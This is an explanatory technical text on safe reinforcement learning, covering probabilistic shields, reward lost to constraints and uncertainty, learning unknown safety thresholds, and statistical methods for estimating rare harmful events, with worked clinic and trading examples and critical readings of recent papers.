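A filter that blocks every action with any risk is too strict for a budget such as 0.0002. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a filter, called a shield, that limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The agent's state includes a risk allowance, which starts at the budget. With each action, the agent also chooses an allowance for each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed the current allowance, and none may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from its state.

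Every policy the shield permits provably stays within the budget, and the best of these policies is provably the best safe policy. In practice, the designer can only approximate the smallest achievable risk. As the approximation improves, the return approaches the best safe return, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the budget. In the three-action example, the shield would let the agent mix actions as long as their average event probability was at most 0.0002, so the agent could find the mixture that earns 8.22.

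The method must be given the probabilities that govern safety, but not the rewards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks such as crossing a bridge over lava and playing a version of Pac-Man, with budgets from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within the budget throughout. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and CPO also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every task. On the bridge tasks, a safe policy could earn almost the maximum reward of 1, so the constraint accounted for very little of the reward those agents missed.

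### The cost of an over-strict filter

Real filters sometimes block acceptable actions, which reduces reward. If a filter does this in a fraction *f* of episodes, and the replacement action earns Δ less, the average return falls by *f*Δ. Suppose the budget is 0.0001 and a filter wrongly replaces one cautious action in five with deferring. The return drops from 8 to 7. If the designer adds a safety margin and blocks every action with an event probability above 0.00005, the return drops to 3.

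Oh and colleagues chose such a margin for their value-based filter by trying a range of thresholds and picking the ones with the highest return and fewest violations. These were 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task. This trial and error wouldn't work for an event that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

A filter can be worth having even when most of its alarms are false, as happens when the event is rare. Suppose the clinic obtains a blood test that detects nine out of ten patients who would die from the full dose and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the others. A filter replaces the full dose with deferral whenever the test is positive. Among 10,000 patients, it blocks about 509 full doses, only 9 of which would have been fatal. The event probability falls to 0.0001, the same as for the cautious treatment, and the average return is 9.64 instead of 8. With a false-alarm rate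 of 50 per cent, the average return would be only 6.5. The filter earns more than the cautious treatment as long as the false-alarm rate is below about 28 per cent. The gain comes from the test, which makes new policies available to the clinic.

A filter also reduces reward if the designer adds it only after training. Suppose a filter replaces the aggressive action with deferral and allows the cautious one. An agent that trained without the filter keeps choosing the aggressive action, so it defers every time and earns 3. If it had trained with the filter, it would have learned that the cautious action earns 8. In vehicle studies cited by Oh and colleagues, this kind of mismatch led to "chattering", where the controller repeatedly attempts an unsafe action and the filter corrects it each time.

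A filter is also only as reliable as its check. Besanson recommends enforcing strict rules on AI agents while they run, and tested such a system on a simulated purchasing task over 50 runs. The system allowed no violations of these rules when the checks were exact. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks, the number of violations grew with the error rate. This kind of check works for a rule such as a spending limit, which a program can verify before the purchase. But nobody can observe a fatal drug reaction in advance, so a filter has to block the treatments that might cause it.

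### Signs of trouble

If an agent refuses to act, the penalty or multiplier is probably too high. In the three-action example, such an agent would earn 3 and cause no events, despite a budget of 0.0001. An unused budget and a low return together suggest a large shortfall, which the designer can test by lowering the penalty and checking whether the return rises before the cost reaches the limit. The designer can also train the same agent without any penalty. If it still earns little, it has not learned the task, as happened with the constrained four-legged robots in Safety Gym. Sometimes the agent avoids only certain places. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a neural network that sets a separate multiplier for each state can wrongly penalise safe states close to a hazard.

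Oscillation shows up in a plot of the multiplier, the cost and the return over training. If all three cycle together, the quality of the final policy depends on when training stops. The designer can slow down the policy updates, use one of the damped controllers, or draw at random from the policies of a full cycle. If the multiplier jumps only after single events and drifts down between them, the batches are too small for an event this rare, and changing the controller won't help much.

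Frequent overrides do not prove that an agent is losing reward, because training with a filter gives it no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions if the replacement is as good as anything else it could do. The designer should compare the replacement with the best action that the filter would have allowed. If that action earns clearly more, either the agent has not adapted to the filter or it needs more training. Checking a sample of the blocked actions can also show whether the filter is too strict. Even when overrides do not reduce reward, the agent depends on the filter for safety and may do serious harm if someone later removes it.

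## Limiting risk while the hazards are still being learned

A learner that doesn't yet know how dangerous its actions are loses reward in two further ways. It has to leave a margin below the budget in case the true risk is higher than its estimate, though this margin can shrink as data accumulate. It also gets no information about actions it never tries, so those actions may stay ruled out forever.

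Suppose the clinic has a budget of 0.0001 and knows that deferring is safe. Its data on the cautious treatment show only that the event probability is at most *u*. To be sure of staying within the budget, the clinic can give the cautious treatment to a randomly chosen fraction 0.0001/*u* of patients and defer for the rest.

| Upper bound *u* | Share treated cautiously | Average return | Shortfall from 8 |
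|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25% | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.0002 | 50% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.000125 | 80% | 7 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 8 | 0 |

The true probability is 0.0001 in every row. If the clinic knew this, it would treat everyone cautiously and earn 8. Any shortfall from 8 is entirely due to not knowing the probability, and it adds to the loss of 2 that the budget causes even when the probability is known. A clinic that deferred for everyone until someone proved the treatment safe could earn 3 indefinitely, because deferring yields no data about the drug.

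### Regret and cumulative violation

Researchers track the price of learning with two running totals. For policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ used in *T* training episodes,

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J^*_{\text{safe}}-J(\pi_t)\big),\qquad \text{Violation}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big)$$

*Regret* is the reward missed compared with using the best safe policy from the start, so it excludes the reward loss from requiring safety. *Cumulative violation* is the total amount by which expected cost has exceeded the budget.

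If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes *T*, the average gap per episode stays the same. If regret grows like √*T*, the average gap shrinks like 1/√*T*, so running four times as many episodes halves it.

Because the violation is a signed sum, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. With a budget of 0.0001, one aggressive episode exceeds the budget by 0.0009, and nine deferrals each fall below it by 0.0001. The cumulative violation is zero, although one patient faced ten times the permitted risk. Counting only the excesses would give a violation of 0.0009. The regret over the ten episodes is 43.

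### When the limit itself is unknown

In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) study CMDPs in which the agent must also learn the constraint thresholds. Their examples include a self-driving car in a country with different traffic laws and a trial of a new drug. Each constraint requires the expected total of a safety score to be at least a threshold α. Whenever the agent takes an action, it observes a noisy sample of the threshold for that action in that state.

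The agent averages the samples from a window of recent episodes, which lengthens as training goes on. The average $\hat\alpha$ has a confidence width of

$$\zeta=\min\Big\{H,\ \sqrt{\frac{4H^2\ln(mSAHT/\delta)}{\max\{1,N\}}}\Big\}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *m* the number of constraints, and *S* and *A* the numbers of states and actions. *N* is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state, at this step of the episode, within the window. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within its width of the true value. Once the width is below its cap of *H*, quadrupling *N* halves the width. The width for an action the agent never tries stays at the cap.

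The *pessimistic threshold* is $\hat\alpha+\zeta$ and the *optimistic threshold* is $\hat\alpha-\zeta$. For an estimate $\hat\alpha$ of 0.90 with a width $\zeta$ of 0.04, they are 0.94 and 0.86. When the estimates are within their widths of the true values, any policy that meets the pessimistic threshold also meets the true one.

Zuo and He's algorithm, SPOT, uses either a pessimistic or an optimistic threshold in a Lagrangian method. Theorem 2 (pessimistic) and Theorem 3 (optimistic) show that, with high probability, regret and cumulative violation grow no faster than √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors. Algorithms that know the threshold have bounds of the same order. The theorems assume that at least one policy meets the chosen threshold with a margin, and the proof treats the average threshold as fixed, although the driving example suggests that it changes.

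Even the pessimistic version can violate the constraint during training, because it uses a pessimistic threshold but an optimistic estimate of how well a policy scores against it, and its multiplier starts at zero.

Zuo and He infer from the two theorems that pessimistic thresholds reduce violations but increase regret. This is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it, because they give only upper bounds, and a method with a larger upper bound doesn't necessarily do worse. The regret bounds fit the claim, since the pessimistic one has an extra factor that grows with the number of states and actions. The violation bounds fit it less well because, with several constraints, one term of the pessimistic bound grows in proportion to the number of constraints, while the matching optimistic term grows only with its square root. The paper has no experiments that could settle the question.

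A designer can also choose a threshold between the two extremes with a blending parameter τ:

$$\alpha_\tau=\tau(\hat\alpha-\zeta)+(1-\tau)(\hat\alpha+\zeta)=\hat\alpha+(1-2\tau)\zeta$$

Setting τ to 0 gives the pessimistic threshold, 0.5 gives the estimate itself, and 1 gives the optimistic threshold. In the numerical example, τ = 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.92. The theorems cover only τ = 0 and τ = 1. Zuo and He call the extension to other values straightforward but don't carry it out. The choice of τ matters most early in training, because its effect shrinks as ζ does.

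### Harms that a learner can't afford to discover

These √*T* results assume that rewards and costs are bounded, so a learner can make up for any single mistake later. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) drops this assumption. It considers a *bandit* problem, in which each choice earns a reward but doesn't affect later situations. In every round, the agent sees an input and either *commits*, applying a policy it already has, or *abstains*. If it abstains, it earns 0 and doesn't learn what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

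Without further assumptions, the problem cannot be solved, because the agent may have to guess which of two actions brings unlimited gain and which brings unlimited loss. Liaw and Plaut therefore assume that the policy works on familiar inputs and that its reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs. They measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a central point.

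They first show that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, then for some reward function, always committing in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once.

Caution doesn't always help either. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, *L* is 1 and every input is at distance 1,000. Committing might earn 1 everywhere, or it might earn 1 minus the distance, which is −999 at these inputs. Both possibilities give the same reward at the central point, so the agent can tell them apart only by committing. A single trial loses 999 if committing is harmful, but an agent that never tries it misses 1,000 over all the rounds if committing is beneficial. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds in both cases.

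When some inputs are familiar, an agent with a safe fallback can learn from those and abstain on the rest. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln *T* around the central point and divides it into small cells. The agent always abstains outside the region. In each cell, it commits until the data show that committing there is harmful. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round tends to zero.

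The fallback limits the harm a trial can do but doesn't prevent it. With *L* = 1 and 500,000 rounds, the radius is about 13, so one trial can still lose about 13 in expectation. Learning is also slow when inputs have many features. Ignoring logarithmic factors and inputs outside the region, halving the bound on average regret takes about 8 times as many rounds with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with ten.

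Liaw and Plaut simulated four cases with one feature. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. A standard algorithm did well in three but very badly in the only case where caution was essential. In that case, very unfamiliar inputs were fairly common and committing on them was harmful.

In the clinic, this approach would mean treating patients who resemble those in earlier trials and deferring treatment for the others. It would fail if one of two otherwise similar patients had a fatal drug allergy, because their outcomes would then differ sharply. Deferring is not perfectly safe either, since late treatment can be fatal.

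### Overcaution after early failures

A learner can also become too cautious by chance. If the true probability of death is 0.0001 per patient, the clinic has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing at least one death among its first 100 cautiously treated patients. One death would put the estimated risk at 0.01, a hundred times the true value. If the clinic then abandoned the treatment, it would never collect the data to correct the estimate and would lose 5 per patient from then on.

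*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening to trained agents. In a grid world, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into water, which ended the episode with a penalty. After early failures, a standard agent assigned similarly low values to all states, including the safe ones. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. A second agent, which also received each cell's distance to the nearest water, kept exploring and learned to reach the goal.

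Real agents rarely have such information, so Mani and colleagues trained a network on all of the agent's past experience to estimate how many steps a state is from danger. The agent received this estimate as part of the state. They added the network to several existing algorithms, including CPO and CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. The table shows averages over five training runs on two simulated tasks: turning a pen in a robot hand without dropping it, and driving through traffic.

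| Algorithm | Pen: return | Pen: failures in training | Driving: success rate | Driving: total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 6,667 | 9% | 2,715 |
| CPO with danger estimate | 7,176 | 4,797 | 47% | 1,997 |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 5,752 | 22% | 2,966 |
| CRPO with danger estimate | 8,800 | 4,626 | 53% | 2,889 |

CPO's return on the pen task rose by 73 per cent with the estimate, and its failures fell by 28 per cent. The constraint was the same, so plain CPO missed much of the reward because it had not learned well enough. The runs varied widely, however, with a standard deviation in CPO's return of 1,798 without the estimate and 1,392 with it.

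When Mani and colleagues gave safety more weight during training, all the agents failed less often but still had lower returns, though the danger estimate improved this trade-off. The network also needed thousands of failures to learn from, which a clinic could never accept. It estimates danger only a limited number of steps ahead, so it rates the start of a long, irreversible path towards danger as safe.

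### Keeping every training policy safe

Other methods are designed to satisfy the constraint throughout training. They need a safe policy to start from and a model of how wrong their predictions might be.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a conservative policy learned in a simulator or from old data. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the conservative policy. If the total reaches the budget, the conservative policy takes over instead, much as a safety filter would. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10, and the predicted remaining cost is 8, plus 9 for uncertainty. The total is 27, so the conservative policy takes over. Once more data have cut the allowance for uncertainty to 3, the total is 21 and the agent may proceed.

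Under their assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with high probability, and that average regret tends to zero. The agent has to explore deliberately because the best policy may lie outside the set it can currently show to be safe, and the data that would enlarge that set may come from states where it expects little reward. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states. In tests on a small remote-controlled race car, the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the conservative one, and the constraint held throughout.

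Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many possible models of the environment and require the policy to keep its expected cost slightly below the allowed limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the truth, and the extra margin covers the remaining difference. They prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training stays within the original limit. The proof can require a very large number of samples, and the experiments used far fewer. In two simulated balancing tasks, the method met the constraint at every iteration, while a version that checked only the average model violated it.

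Their second theorem helps distinguish temporary from permanent losses. After finitely many episodes, the algorithm finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can safely reach. These policies stay within the budget by a set margin and are connected to the starting policy by a continuous series of policies that keep the same margin. If the best safe policy can be reached only through unsafe ones, more data won't help the algorithm find it.

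In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a guarantee reduces a language model's reward. Their method adds to the objective the logarithm of the remaining safety margin, which falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. It also prevents each update from using up more than half of the margin. They compared it with a Lagrangian-type method over 300 updates of Qwen2.5-3B, using simulated human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

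| | Final helpfulness (start: 2.39) | Policies over the limit | Smallest safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy kept safe | 2.74 | None | +0.025 |
| Lagrangian-type method | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |

Part of the 0.20 difference comes from policies that broke the limit. The Lagrangian-type method's policies that met the limit averaged 2.86, which reduces the difference to 0.12. The experiment trained only eight parameters and had three runs, so the size of the difference may not carry over to full-scale training.

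More training could narrow the gap, but halving the permitted distance from the best safe policy multiplies the main term in the proven requirement for human judgments by 256. The designer must also reduce the weight on the logarithm, because a fixed weight permanently keeps the policy away from the limit.

### A procedure for loosening the margin

1. **Start from a policy that is known to be safe, with room to spare.** The clinic can start by deferring. If the starting policy already uses the whole budget, there is no room for trials.
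2. **Set the margin from the uncertainty.** The designer should choose an acceptable chance of error for the whole of training and divide it among the updates. For a 5 per cent chance over 300 updates, each update may have an error probability of about 0.00017.
3. **Decide in advance what evidence will loosen the margin.** Only trials of the uncertain action should count. A year without deaths among deferred patients says nothing about the cautious treatment. The rule should also state how trials can resume after an early failure, such as with a small share of patients under closer monitoring.
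4. **Recalculate three returns as data arrive.** These are the best return under the pessimistic risk estimate, under the central estimate, and without the constraint. With an upper bound of 0.0004 and a central estimate of 0.0001, the clinic gets 4.25, 8 and 10. The current price of uncertainty is 3.75, and the estimated reward loss is 2.
5. **Plot the price of uncertainty against the number of relevant trials.** If it keeps falling, the loss is probably temporary. If it levels off, the designer should check whether the agent has stopped trying the action or the method has a fixed margin. If the price falls but the agent's actual return doesn't rise, the agent may be unable to reach the better policy safely, or it may simply have learned badly.

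A loss that is temporary in theory can outlast the decision-maker. If the clinic needs 30,000 more cautious treatments to close the gap and gives 500 a year, closing it will take 60 years. The clinic should treat the loss as permanent when it judges the budget, or look for evidence from other hospitals.

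## Comparing safe and unsafe policies when harmful events are seldom observed

The rarer an event is, the more test episodes it takes to see one. Until the first event appears, a dangerous policy looks better than it is.

### A clean test record

Suppose a tester runs the aggressive action from the three-action example for 1,000 episodes and subtracts *H* = 5,000 from the reward for each harmful event. The true mean reward is 5 per episode, but the measured mean depends on how many events occur.

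| Events in 1,000 episodes | Chance | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 5 |
| 2 | 18% | 0 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −5 or lower |

The measured mean is correct when averaged over many such tests, but a tester usually runs only one, and more than a third of tests of the aggressive action contain no event. The cautious action has a true mean of 7.5, but 90 per cent of its tests contain no event and give a measured mean of 8. If the tester compares the two actions over 1,000 episodes each, the aggressive action has the higher measured mean about 40 per cent of the time, although its true mean is 2.5 lower.

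Error bars do not reveal this. When every sampled episode earns exactly 10, the standard error calculated from the sample is zero, even though the true standard error is 5.

Choosing among many policies makes the problem worse. If a designer tests ten policies that are all as dangerous as the aggressive one, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one completes its 1,000 episodes without an event. That policy will have the highest score, but its clean record is almost no evidence of safety, because at least one of the ten was nearly certain to have a clean record. The designer can remove this effect by testing the chosen policy again on new episodes.

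### The rule of three

A clean record still limits how dangerous a policy can be. If the event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent episodes, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the *rule of three*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect drug companies to use it for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels; at 99 per cent, for example, the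 3 becomes 4.6.

| Bound on the event probability | Clean episodes needed | Clinic (2,000 patients a year) | Trading desk (250 days a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 1.5 years | 12 years |
| 0.0002 | 15,000 | 7.5 years | 60 years |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 15 years | 120 years |

A policy can be well within the budget and still fail such a test. The cautious action has an event probability of 0.0001, half the 0.0002 limit, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 15,000 episodes without an event. A longer test can allow some events. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 if one event is allowed and 6.3 if two are. A test of about 97,000 episodes that allows up to 12 events would pass the cautious action about four times in five and still reject a policy with an event probability of 0.0002 95 per cent of the time.

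The calculation also assumes that the tester would have noticed any event that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The bound for a subgroup depends on the subgroup's size. If a trial of 15,000 patients includes only 100 people over 80, and none of them has an event, the upper bound on their risk is 3 per cent. The true risk may be far lower.

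The episodes must also come from one fixed policy. An agent that updates its policy every 1,000 episodes never collects 15,000 harm-free episodes under any single policy.

### Making failures more common in tests

In a simulator, a tester can make dangerous situations more frequent and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. The tester draws situations $s_1,\dots,s_n$ from a distribution *Q* that favours dangerous ones and weights each result by how likely the situation really is:

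$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}\,f(s_i)$$

Here *P* is the real distribution, and *f* is 1 if the harmful event happens and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one day in 1,000 is a crash day, and the trading desk's aggressive position fails on every crash day and on no other day. If the simulator makes half of all days crash days, each failure counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a failure. A run of 1,000 simulated days produces about 500 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001, with a standard error of about 3 per cent of the estimate. Without importance sampling, the desk would have to simulate about a million days to get the same precision.

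The estimate is unbiased if *Q* gives some probability to every situation in which the policy can fail, but the result of a single simulation can still be far off. Suppose the cautious position fails on one crash day in ten, but also on one calm day in 10,000, when a trading partner defaults. Its true failure probability is about 0.0002. A simulation with 500 calm days has a 95 per cent chance of containing no default, and the estimate is then about 0.0001, half the true value. If a default occurs, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about ten times the true value. The tester must also know how common crashes are. If two days in 1,000 are crash days and the tester assumes one, the estimate of the crash risk will be half the true value.

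Importance sampling therefore works best when failures cluster in a few situations that the tester can find. Kim, Gu and colleagues found such clusters in language models solving school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). One model made 82 per cent of its errors on one type of problem when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method starts by sampling all inputs equally and then shifts, over several rounds, towards the values that appear in failures. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. For another model, it needed between 4 and 16 times as many. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem type with too few failures to estimate, so the results don't show how well the method works for the rarest failures.

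Large weights can make a test less informative than an equally weighted test of the same size. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), He, Tian and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials in which a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. They calculate that these trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. They estimated the original policy's failure rate at 11 per cent, with an interval from 6 to 17 per cent. Drawing some of the situations from the real distribution limits how large a weight can get. Kim and colleagues do this, and so does *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), which uses the weighted results to certify a failure probability with high confidence.

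The randomness can also come from the agent itself. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a language model's weights to make it produce the rare behaviour more often, then correct for the change. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion.

If a tester only wants to know whether a policy can fail, searching for failures is enough. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a predictor of which starting conditions lead to failure. In two cases, the researchers used it to find failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing. They also found that finding a single failure by random testing could take more resources than training the agent. But unless the results are weighted to correct for how the starting conditions were chosen, such a search doesn't show how often failures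 happen. A search that finds no failures also doesn't put an upper limit on their probability.

### Extrapolating from the largest costs

*Extreme value theory* uses the large costs that a tester has seen to estimate the probability of larger ones. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold *t* approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. If $N_t$ of *n* episodes had a cost above *t*, then

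$$\mathbb{P}(C>t+x)\approx\frac{N_t}{n}\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ describes the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. The tester chooses the σ and ξ that best fit the observed excesses.

Suppose the trading desk lost more than 100 on 50 of the last 1,000 days, and the fitted scale is 100. The table shows what the curve implies for a loss above 1,000, which the desk has never had.

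| Shape ξ | Chance of losing more than 1,000 in a day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 162,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 600 |

With 50 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.17 when the true value is 0.2, so the desk can't rule out any of the three.

The method also assumes that a disaster is a larger version of losses that have already happened. This may be true of market losses. In the clinic, a fatal allergic reaction is not an extreme case of the discomfort that monitoring causes, so a curve fitted to discomfort gives no information about fatal reactions. In the three-action example, every episode without the event has zero cost, so there are no smaller losses to fit a curve to.

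*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the theory during training. Its algorithm, EVO, adds a safety margin to the usual limit on average cost:

$$J_c(\pi)+q\le d$$

EVO collects the episodes whose cost is above the average, fits a generalised Pareto curve to the excesses and sets *q* to a chosen quantile of that curve. With a budget of 25 and a *q* of 8, for example, the average cost may not exceed 17. *q* grows as the fitted tail gets heavier. EVO also trains more often on the experiences with the most extreme rewards and costs.

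The researchers tested EVO on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. They trained each method six times for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. On the navigation tasks, EVO started above the cost limit, quickly came within it and stayed there. On the speed tasks, it never exceeded the cost limit. EVO's return was comparable to CPO's, which limits only the average cost, and higher than the returns of some methods designed to avoid all violations. On one navigation task, CPO earned more than EVO but broke the cost limit. When the researchers replaced EVO's fitted margin with a constant one, the agent still met the constraint but earned less, which suggests that adapting the margin to the tail saves some reward.

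"Zero violations" here applies only to averages. The learning curves show average cost, and the guarantee covers the expected cost of each new policy, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. The statistical basis is also weak, because the theory requires a high threshold but EVO uses the mean as its threshold, and the main experiments fitted the tail curve to only 20 samples. To get more data, EVO reuses costs from older policies and multiplies each one by how much more likely the new policy is to take the same action. That correction is meant for averages, and when it is used to fit a tail, an old cost of 10 with a multiplier of 3 becomes a cost of 30 that no episode had. The researchers also report that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are only slightly larger than ordinary ones.

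The tasks suit the method because their costs build up over many steps, so a very bad episode is a worse version of a moderately bad one. The results are good evidence that a margin based on the tail can control such costs without losing much return. They provide little evidence about a single event that happens once in thousands of episodes.

### A benchmark with an artificial rare cost

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, compared return and tail cost directly. They trained seven methods on five simulated tasks, running each method five times per task for about a million steps per run. Three tasks used a small navigating robot (Goal1, Button1 and Push1), one used a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper) and one used a four-legged robot (Ant).

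Instead of using the tasks' own safety costs, they wrapped every task in an artificial one:

$$c=c_a\lVert a\rVert^2+c_b\,\mathbf{1}\{\lVert o\rVert>15\}$$

The first term is a small penalty for forceful actions *a*. The second adds 5 or 10 at every step where the length of the robot's observation vector *o* exceeds 15. Hou and colleagues describe this as a stress test, because the threshold of 15 doesn't correspond to the same physical hazard in each task.

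Of the seven methods, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, CPO and FOCOPS limit average cost, while CPPO, QR PPO and WCSAC also take account of the tail of the cost distribution. The paper introduces the seventh, BCPPO, which trains five networks to predict future cost and penalises actions on which they disagree. The penalty comes from an option-pricing formula but reduces to a constant times the disagreement. It applies only while the multiplier on average cost is above zero, as it was in 14 per cent of the logged updates.

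Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the budget for average cost but exceeded it in tail cost. Limiting average cost therefore left some policies with high tail costs, but only about one in ten.

The table gives the average return and tail cost for three of the tasks. Costs are per step.

| Method | Goal1: return | Goal1: tail cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: tail cost | Push1: return | Push1: tail cost |
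|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 17.4 | 0.17 | 773 | 0.013 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| CPPO | 17.1 | 0.05 | 607 | 0.009 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| QR PPO | 10.0 | 0.35 | 533 | 0.011 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 2.01 | 3,498 | 0.099 | 0.41 | 1.33 |
| CPO | 25.1 | 1.70 | 2,341 | 0.015 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| FOCOPS | 16.3 | 3.46 | 3,223 | 0.180 | −0.29 | 6.20 |
| WCSAC | −0.01 | 0.006 | 3,129 | 0.016 | −2.25 | 1.08 |
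| *Budget for average cost* | | *0.65* | | *0.016* | | *0.65* |

On Push1, BCPPO had both the highest return and the lowest tail cost. On Goal1, its return was only 7 per cent lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its tail cost was 91 per cent lower. CPO had a higher return than either, at 25.1, but its average cost of 1.12 was well over the budget. On Hopper, BCPPO's tail cost was 87 per cent lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its return was 78 per cent lower.

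The Hopper result probably overstates how much return is lost by making the tail safer. WCSAC earned four times as much as BCPPO with only a slightly higher tail cost. The three methods with low returns, BCPPO, CPPO and QR PPO, are also the ones that Hou and colleagues implemented in their own PPO code, while PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS come from an established library. The same three did worse on Ant, earning between 797 and 1,287, while the library methods earned between 3,792 and 4,574. All six stayed far below Ant's cost budget of 3.4, and BCPPO's penalty was active in only 0.1 per cent of the logged updates. Much of the missing return on these two tasks is therefore likely due to poor training rather than the safety constraint.

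Some of the results also contain no rare events. In the final tests on Hopper, none of the BCPPO policies triggered a spike, so their tail cost measures only how forcefully the robot moved. On Goal1, only two of the five BCPPO policies triggered any spikes.

Hou and colleagues tested each policy on 20 episodes. The worst 5 per cent of 20 episodes is one episode, so the reported CVaR is the highest cost among the 20. An event that happens in 5 per cent of episodes on average has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in such a test. For the aggressive action, whose true CVaR at 95 per cent is 100, the reported CVaR would be 0 about 98 per cent of the time and 5,000 otherwise.

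Five training runs is also a small number, given how much the results varied. BCPPO's return on Push1 was 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.53, and the Goal1 returns of BCPPO and PPO-Lagrangian both had standard deviations above 6. There were 30 comparisons, each between BCPPO and one other method on one task. BCPPO was at least as good on both measures in 13 of them, and better on one but worse on the other in 17. The 95 per cent intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three of the 30.

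In shorter training runs, removing the penalty for disagreement between networks lowered both the tail cost and the return on Button1 but raised both on Push1, so the benchmark does not show that this penalty lowers the tail cost. BCPPO also stops the multiplier's accumulated error from growing once the multiplier has reached its limit. Removing that rule had a more consistent effect, raising the average tail cost in all three tasks tested.

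### Ratios of safety to reward

A comparison of safe and unsafe policies can be reduced to a single number. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) does this for SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns safe behaviour from human demonstrations. The paper divides the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in reward, both relative to SAC, an agent trained without a constraint. A higher ratio means the agent gained more safety for each unit of reward it gave up.

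| Task | SAC's reward | SafeQIL's reward | Fall in reward | Fall in cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.47 | 5.27 | 81% | 30% | 0.38 |
| Drive in a circle | 58.81 | 27.06 | 54% | 93% | 1.71 |
| Press buttons | 19.49 | −3.81 | 120% | 77% | 0.64 |
| Push a box | 1.50 | −0.62 | 141% | 77% | 0.54 |

Percentages of reward are unreliable because the zero point of a reward scale is often arbitrary. On the box task, SAC earned 1.50, so a fall of 2.12 is a 141 per cent loss. If the designer added 10 to the reward of every episode, the agents would behave the same, but SafeQIL's ratio would rise from 0.54 to about 4.2. This would change comparisons between tasks but not the ranking within a task.

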